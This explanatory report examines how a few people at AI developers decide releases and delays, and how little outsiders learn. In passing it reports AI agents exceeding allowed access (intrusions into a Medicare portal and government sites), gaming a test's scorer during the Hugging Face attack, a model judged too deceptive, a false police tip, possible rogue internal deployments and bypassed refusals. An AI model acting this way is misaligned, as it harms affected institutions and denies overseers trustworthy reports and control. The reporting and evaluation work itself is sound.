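Before such an update, OpenAI's staff ran automated tests and safety checks, and experienced testers talked to the model. A small share of users then received it so that staff could compare their reactions with other users'. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

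OpenAI's explanation of the decision to release the update says "we" and names no one. The update was a routine change of personality, and OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The Safety and Security Committee was probably not involved, since sycophancy wasn't among the severe harms that the framework covers. The testers knew enough to object but couldn't stop the release. OpenAI later promised to let concerns like theirs block a launch even when the metrics look good.

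Users had a lot of influence, first in favour of the update and then against it. OpenAI had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in the trial also preferred the new version. After the full release, people posted examples of absurd flattery, and on Sunday 27 April Altman publicly admitted the problem. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day, which was possible only because the model ran on machines OpenAI controlled.

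A small group made this decision, but they followed their measurements of what customers liked, and different people with the same data might well have made the same choice. Customers could reverse it quickly because anyone who opened ChatGPT could see the fault. Few people could have noticed a fault that appeared only in internal use.

### Behemoth: a model that wasn't good enough

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, while it was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had moved the release from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Some staff doubted that the model was enough of an advance to justify a release, and senior executives blamed the team that had built it.

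In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had delayed its release because of poor internal results. Leading members of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory were discussing whether to drop it and develop a closed model instead, a change Mark Zuckerberg would have to approve.

Few people made these decisions. Zuckerberg made the final one, and because he held about 61% of Meta's votes, he had no reason to fear being overruled. Outsiders who had expected to download Behemoth learned of the delay from the press. But Zuckerberg controlled only the timing of the release, and the results of a year's engineering work, along with better models from competitors, had already made an early release unattractive. A chief executive without voting control would probably have delayed it too.

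Zuckerberg had much more freedom over what to do after the delay. Meta's engineers did not make him set up a new laboratory or consider giving up open-weight releases, so his control mattered more for this change of strategy than for the delay.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release cancelled after testing

OpenAI made a safety decision of this kind in September 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had given two reasons for slowing down: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses a reward signal.

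OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave Astra that rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to any model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI's written rule requires safeguards during development at this threshold, so the rule and the test results left the company's leadership less discretion than usual. They still had to judge when the safeguards were good enough to resume.

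The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex. On 28 September, hours after the Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

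Researchers at OpenAI had raised these concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). It isn't clear from the coverage who made the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have advised and the leadership would have decided. The safety committee could have halted the launch if the leadership had approved it, but nobody outside the company could have forced OpenAI to release or withhold the model.

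The testers had more influence here than they had over GPT-4o. They had evidence of specific bad behaviour instead of a feeling, and OpenAI had just spent the summer dealing with models that exceeded their permissions. Somebody still had to judge how much deception was too much, because the framework's thresholds cover what a model can do and Jain's objections were about how it behaved.

Accepting the testers' advice seems to have done little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and by late that month the company was level with Anthropic again on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Such advice is easier to accept when a better version is a few weeks away, so this case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a warning that threatened a year's work.

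OpenAI has been moving the decision to an earlier stage. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still writing the rules to make this a formal practice. In October, about two months after the pause began, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* included plans to resume frontier training behind stronger containment.

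### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced several restrictions at once, and some press reports treated them as one. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to copy it. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while testing continued.

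Amodei also announced a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it may extend the pretraining delay.

This delay is the clearest of the four cases in which a few people made the choice. No incident prompted it, according to the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's published policy didn't require it either, because neither of the conditions about competitors clearly applied. Amodei writes that "we recently decided", and under the policy "we" would normally mean him and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Trust could have objected, and the directors could in principle have replaced him, but there is no sign that they wanted to.

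He was also under pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The critics, who wanted much more than six weeks, may have influenced the decision but could not force it.

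Nolan notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. A sharp fall would have made another delay harder, even though shareholders couldn't have outvoted the founders. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing over a year, or about $8 billion for six weeks. During a delay, it can still use the chips to serve customers, run experiments and further train the models it already has.

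That flexibility made some LessWrong readers suspicious. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably speak out if such a public claim were false. A third pointed to the sacrifices Anthropic had accepted, especially the transfer of staff. Amodei wrote that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

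The transfers are better evidence than the dates, because outsiders don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started the run. The pretraining team must have known about the delay when it began in November, while the public heard at the end of the month. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have access to Anthropic's models similar to what employees have, and may be able to check some of this, but they have no veto.

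### What a six-week delay changes

The day after the announcement, the AI Futures Project estimated how much the delay matters outside Anthropic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the project's model the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or around 6% of a 42-day delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

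The main reason is that Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and use them to write code. When the run starts in January, it can include methods they found in the meantime, which recovers some of the lost time. Pretraining is only one of the steps that lead to a more capable model, so a late start on one run need not delay the other steps by the same amount. Other developers also keep working.

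Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He also calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because he is measuring the delay against Anthropic's lead over its rivals. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic first place and some of its customers while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

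This result complicates the case for focusing on insiders. Amodei and a few colleagues could make this decision almost alone, and it has consequences for their company, but the date depends mostly on work that continued regardless. The number of people who make a choice indicates how concentrated it is, but doesn't measure how much the choice changes.

The estimate comes from a model of how AI could speed up AI research, and the results vary widely around the median. It measures only time, and if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than the date. It also doesn't show whether competitors will follow Anthropic's example, which is how Amodei hopes to influence the industry. He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, after which those companies often became interested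 in the same practices. If several developers delayed their training runs, the effect could be larger, though each could still carry on with its research.

The same model gives much larger effects for the waiting period. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait while AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to require, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. That calculation generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

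The waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model, while the pretraining delay happens once. When every model helps to build the next, a wait at each step also delays all the later steps. By these estimates, the 14-day experiment could gain several times as much time as the pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps to it, though it got less attention.

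## What the companies know that outsiders do not

People who learn of a decision after it has taken effect can protest it, but they can't help make it. Secrecy can therefore leave a decision to a few people even where the rules give many a say.

Frontier developers usually keep to themselves how much compute and what data went into a model, which models they haven't released, what those models do inside the company, which tests went badly, and what they plan to train next. Much of this comes out eventually, so the delay matters as well as how much outsiders learn.

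### A score for openness

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have measured part of this gap with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's main model, such as whether the company has disclosed the compute used in the final training run. The score is the number of yes answers.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on the model each offered as its flagship in May 2025. Seven companies each submitted a report about themselves. The researchers collected public information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored each question separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

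The average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score, 14. The table shows the percentage of questions that seven frontier developers satisfied in four areas.

| Developer | Where the data came from | Compute | Risks | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 60% | 63% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 20% | 88% |
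| Meta | 33% | 22% | 20% | 50% |
| xAI | 0% | 11% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 44% | 20% | 63% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 11% | 0% | 63% |

All seven companies disclosed more about how they release models than about what goes into them. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses and aren't frontier developers, disclosed how they organise the teams that build and deploy their models. Anyone counting the people who make the decisions would want that information first.

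In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions for 2025, left only nine unchanged, and made some of the others stricter. Part of it probably reflects less openness, because AI21 Labs stopped publishing figures for training compute and energy that it had published a year earlier. The share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Google's fell by six and Anthropic's by five.

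The index covers released models, so a company could score well while hardly mentioning a stronger model that its staff already use. The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that companies have become more open about external releases, but that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal ones.

### How long models stay in-house

A few dated cases give a rough idea of the delay. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, on the blog of the safety research group Redwood Research, that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept o1, its first "reasoning" model, secret for about ten months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented recent case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could start using an early version on 24 February,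 after a 24-hour review of its behaviour, the company's first such review. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

These intervals measure different things. GPT-4's seven months include further training and testing, so OpenAI's staff weren't using the finished product for all of that time. The ten months for o1 start with the first reports of the method behind it, in November 2023, when the model was surely much weaker than the one OpenAI released. Only the Mythos Preview figure starts with widespread internal use. Three cases can't establish a typical delay, but they show that a delay can last from weeks to most of a year.

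During those six weeks, the most capable model in Anthropic's latest Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview greatly outperformed. The card also disclosed that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions, and that using the model had exposed faults in Anthropic's safety processes. Outsiders could not have pressed the company on those faults while staff were discovering them.

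Some models have no planned release, so outsiders' wait for them has no set end. One of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI didn't intend it for the public and let only a small number of staff use it.

Buck guesses that the information gained from a job at a frontier developer is worth about as much as knowing today what you would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. The company staff Buck asked gave similar answers. Buck talks to company staff all the time, so a legislator is probably much further behind.

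Buck also thinks that an ordinary technical employee has more than half of the knowledge that a chief executive has and an outside researcher lacks. If so, hundreds or thousands of people at a developer share much of its private knowledge, far more than the handful who approve a release. Each of them still knows little about other companies.

Buck expects competition to shorten the delays for now, since a developer that withholds a leading model for seven months will probably lose its lead. A company whose AI was speeding up its own research could wait longer without losing its lead, and the public might then be debating decisions after it was too late to reverse them.

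### Breaches that even the companies missed

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this about eight weeks later, in mid-August, while reviewing past tests because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, nearly four weeks after the discovery and 84 days after the incident.

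According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, the message went to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Somebody read it the next day, but the agency did not alert Australia's cyber-intelligence service until 15 September or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but conceded that it should have shared early findings sooner.

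The OpenAI agent that accessed Australia's Medicare portal reached non-public as well as public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI left the case off a list of incidents it published days after notifying the government.

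Anthropic was slow too, taking about two months to detect and report a false tip that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site had marked the tip as spam, but the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

OpenAI also missed the agents that got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, and OpenAI confirmed them in September. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). That total excludes incidents nobody has noticed, so the known delays probably make detection look faster than it is.

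These breaches don't fit the idea that a few informed people steer events. No executive chose to enter the Medicare portal, and for two months none knew it had happened. Insiders did choose how closely to monitor their agents and, once they knew of the breaches, when to tell the people affected. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned management, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't monitoring new models adequately during tests. Management replied that testing had to move fast to meet the release schedule. If the report is right, people who could have improved the monitoring knew of the concern before the attack but were working to a deadline.

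### Outside evaluators

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, and the companies shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make them hard to shut down.

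This is probably the closest look outsiders have had at several rival developers at once, but the companies kept a lot of control over it. Any of them could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the private material METR wanted to use. They could also remove private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material important to its conclusions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central. The companies couldn't veto the report itself, as they could with some earlier evaluations. They provide the model access and computing credits that METR uses in its research.

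In August OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research publish their own 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, although the events leading up to the attack had begun in May. Even so, after reading about 1,300 transcripts, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers to a cybersecurity test and had attacked mainly to learn how to fool its automatic scorer. This corrected an important part of most press accounts, which had said the agents were stealing the answers. OpenAI's own 37-page report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

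The record suggests that evaluators can discover things the public would otherwise never learn, as long as the company gives them access.

### Filings, leaks and OpenAI's training record

A stock-market listing forces some disclosure. Most of the reliable public figures for Anthropic's compute contracts and founder control come from its registration document. According to Görgen, about 80 of the document's 261 pages covered risks. Securities law is meant to protect investors, so it reveals costs, debts and voting rights much more reliably than how a company is using an unreleased model.

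Leaks reveal some of what the companies do not disclose. The public learned of Meta's difficulties with Behemoth from newspapers, and OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only after a press report. A leak requires someone who knows a secret to want to tell it and accept the risk, so outsiders are more likely to hear about decisions that divide the staff than about those everyone inside supports.

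Sometimes a company chooses to publish what it knows. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, here OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from the record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's training staff could watch this acceleration for months before everyone else learned of it, at a time and in a form that OpenAI chose.

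### What the law makes them reveal

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require frontier developers to disclose some information, though the code binds only companies that sign it. The main duties are as follows.

| Rule | What the developer must reveal | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model at release | The public |
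| SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | The same office |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Its safety framework | The public |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incidents, within 72 hours of establishing that one occurred | New York State |
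| EU code | A report on each model, including its use in developing other models, and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |

These duties would have done little for Australia. The reporting deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, and OpenAI took eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and a break-in to a statistics portal probably doesn't qualify. The reports go to officials in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels, with no duty to warn governments elsewhere.

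The other gap is internal use, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a frontier model but not when it only uses the model in-house. The quarterly summaries cover internal use and give a few state officials information that the public lacks. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where companies must submit trial plans and results to the US regulator before and during testing.

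Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models the reports should contain. They propose that each company disclose the share of its internal computing that goes to these models, how long the models work without human direction, how many of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees can use the models and how senior they are. Outsiders could then begin to estimate how many people share in decisions about internal use.

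On 29 September 2026, company leaders signed a voluntary pact at a White House lunch attended by about 20 executives and investors. The pact encourages each developer to hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to a committee that Mark Zuckerberg described as the company's own board, so public authorities receive no new information under the pact.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). On 9 October, OpenAI called their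 conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not described the information.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR but gave him no further details. The company had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

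Both accounts could be largely true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have broken a rule about what to share or how. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing what was shared, and OpenAI can't easily show them that without spreading it further. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, some of which could in principle examine the evidence in private.

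Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff from sharing information with outside evaluators, who depend on employees to explain the company's systems. The three wrote that they feared the dismissals would discourage open disagreement. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

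### Reasons for secrecy, and the replies

Companies have serious reasons to withhold information. A detailed account of their safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Competitors would benefit from knowing about a large pretraining run or how a company divides its compute. Charnock and colleagues add that if one developer revealed a big shift of compute towards automating its own research, others might feel pushed to do the same. Copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason not to disclose their training data.

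Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details, and sharing the rest confidentially with regulators or auditors. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview when it published extensive test results for a model that most people couldn't use.

Sharing can also improve security. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems found several new weaknesses. Konwinski, who wants a more open frontier, cites medicine and aviation as precedents. But the government and METR tests relied on confidential access, so they are better evidence for letting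 in more outside experts than for full publication.

The commercial argument is weaker than it looks if Buck is right that companies have few important technical secrets. Buck's evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. But Buck concedes that developers probably trained the open models partly on the closed models' answers, which makes the gap in methods look smaller than it is.

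The reasons for secrecy also don't apply equally to every kind of information. The danger of misuse justifies keeping a model away from the public, but not hiding that the model exists. Publishing the names of everyone with access might help spies choose targets, but disclosing how many people have access, and which officer or committee approved the model's use, would help a thief or a competitor very little.

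## Whether open-weight models and cheaper training spread the decisions

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, the model, which anyone can download, scored as well as the best closed model on sale about two months earlier. If outsiders can get nearly the best AI so soon, and can train their own at a falling price, the few people who run the frontier developers may decide less than their votes and budgets suggest. How much less depends on which decisions pass to the people who download the weights.

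### What a developer gives up

A company that has a model's weights can run it on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and can train it further for its own purposes. It pays only for the compute. The developer can't raise the price, change the model or retire it. Britain's AI Security Institute lists these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, along with safety research that needs access to the weights. Anthropic briefly had a policy of quietly giving worse answers to some users, which it could not have applied to a model running on somebody else's computers.

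The developer also loses its means of preventing misuse, such as watching for attacks, blocking dangerous requests, banning users and repairing broken safeguards. AISI points out that this loss is permanent because people can copy the weights and pass them on. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the released weights, but people who have them can often remove it with further training.

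Some open-weight models seldom refuse requests even without that treatment. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

The developer still keeps much of the knowledge and control, though. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but did not disclose its training data or the methods specific to it, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Others can train the model further to add a skill or remove a safeguard, but building a much stronger successor takes new data, many experiments, experienced staff and a lot of compute. Z.ai alone decides whether to build GLM's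 next version and whether to share it.

### How many months behind

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two to ten months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis that uses the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between them.

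Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights. By 3 December the lag was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so lags measured on release day, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, make open-weight models look closer than they usually are.

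Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks.

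| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
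| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private benchmarks | Various | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public benchmarks | Various | 4–6 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different models and dates. Epoch AI published its hacking estimate 19 days before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, so the two recent estimates that differ most don't cover the same models.

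The choice of test probably matters more. Developers can prepare for a public benchmark or accidentally train on its questions, but both are unlikely with a private one. Developers can also specialize. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai scores well partly because it serves fewer uses than OpenAI and Anthropic, and because its flagship models have handled only text. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at building working attacks.

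Open-weight models also fall further behind on long tasks. Amazon (2026) reported that the open-weight K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark (77.9 to 75.2). On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 13.1, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and Amazon's own model, Ergo, scored 20.5. Amazon chose the tests and ran many of them itself, but it had no obvious reason to publish a result so unflattering to Ergo.

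AISI saw a smaller difference of the same kind. In one exercise, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has few such exercises and a model may stall from poor planning as well as poor hacking.

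All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and adding six weeks to K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would make it about four and a half months.

It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 in 2026. Using an Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the lag fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. But the LessWrong post found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025, lower than the later four-month estimate. Benchmarks also go out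 of date, since an old test that every model passes would show no gap. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses different benchmarks for each era.

### What a few months are worth

Anthropic used a lead of about five months to protect software. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks without human help. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

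Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people think open ones are dangerous, but Epoch AI's findings also suggest that they are. In October, its researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities also help defenders.

Open-weight models are often cheaper to use than closed ones. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so the cost of running the open models elsewhere may differ.

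A few people at Anthropic decided who got Mythos Preview first and what those users could do with it. But they couldn't decide how long the head start would last, since that depended on how quickly Z.ai and others caught up.

Cotra's concern about small leads becoming large ones also applies to the lead of closed models over open-weight models. If AI research became three times faster, a four-month lead would represent as much progress as a one-year lead does now.

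### How fast training gets cheaper

Outsiders could also gain influence by training their own models, and the price of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two causes: chips do the same arithmetic for less money, and better methods need less arithmetic for the same result.

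The performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The compute needed to recognise images with a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 a year:

2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.41 × 2.52 ≈ 3.6

The actual training costs that Pilz and colleagues cite fell at fairly similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of the price, which implies a factor of about 3.2 a year.

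These figures stop in 2022 and mostly concern image recognition, so they are a rough guide to frontier models today. In Epoch AI's more recent data, DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 and its V3.2 of December 2025 took about the same training compute (4.0 × 10²⁴ and 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations), but R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's general index and V3.2 scored 146.5. That is a gain of about eight points a year without much more compute. Scores at the frontier, where developers also increased their compute, rose by about 14 points a year.

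### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known claim about cheap training is that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure in its technical report by multiplying the 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip hours used for the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the same number of hours. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100, for China to comply with American export controls.

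DeepSeek wrote that its cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, data, the price of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous a month later. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for the equivalent of about 57 days of continuous use. Buying them at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million.

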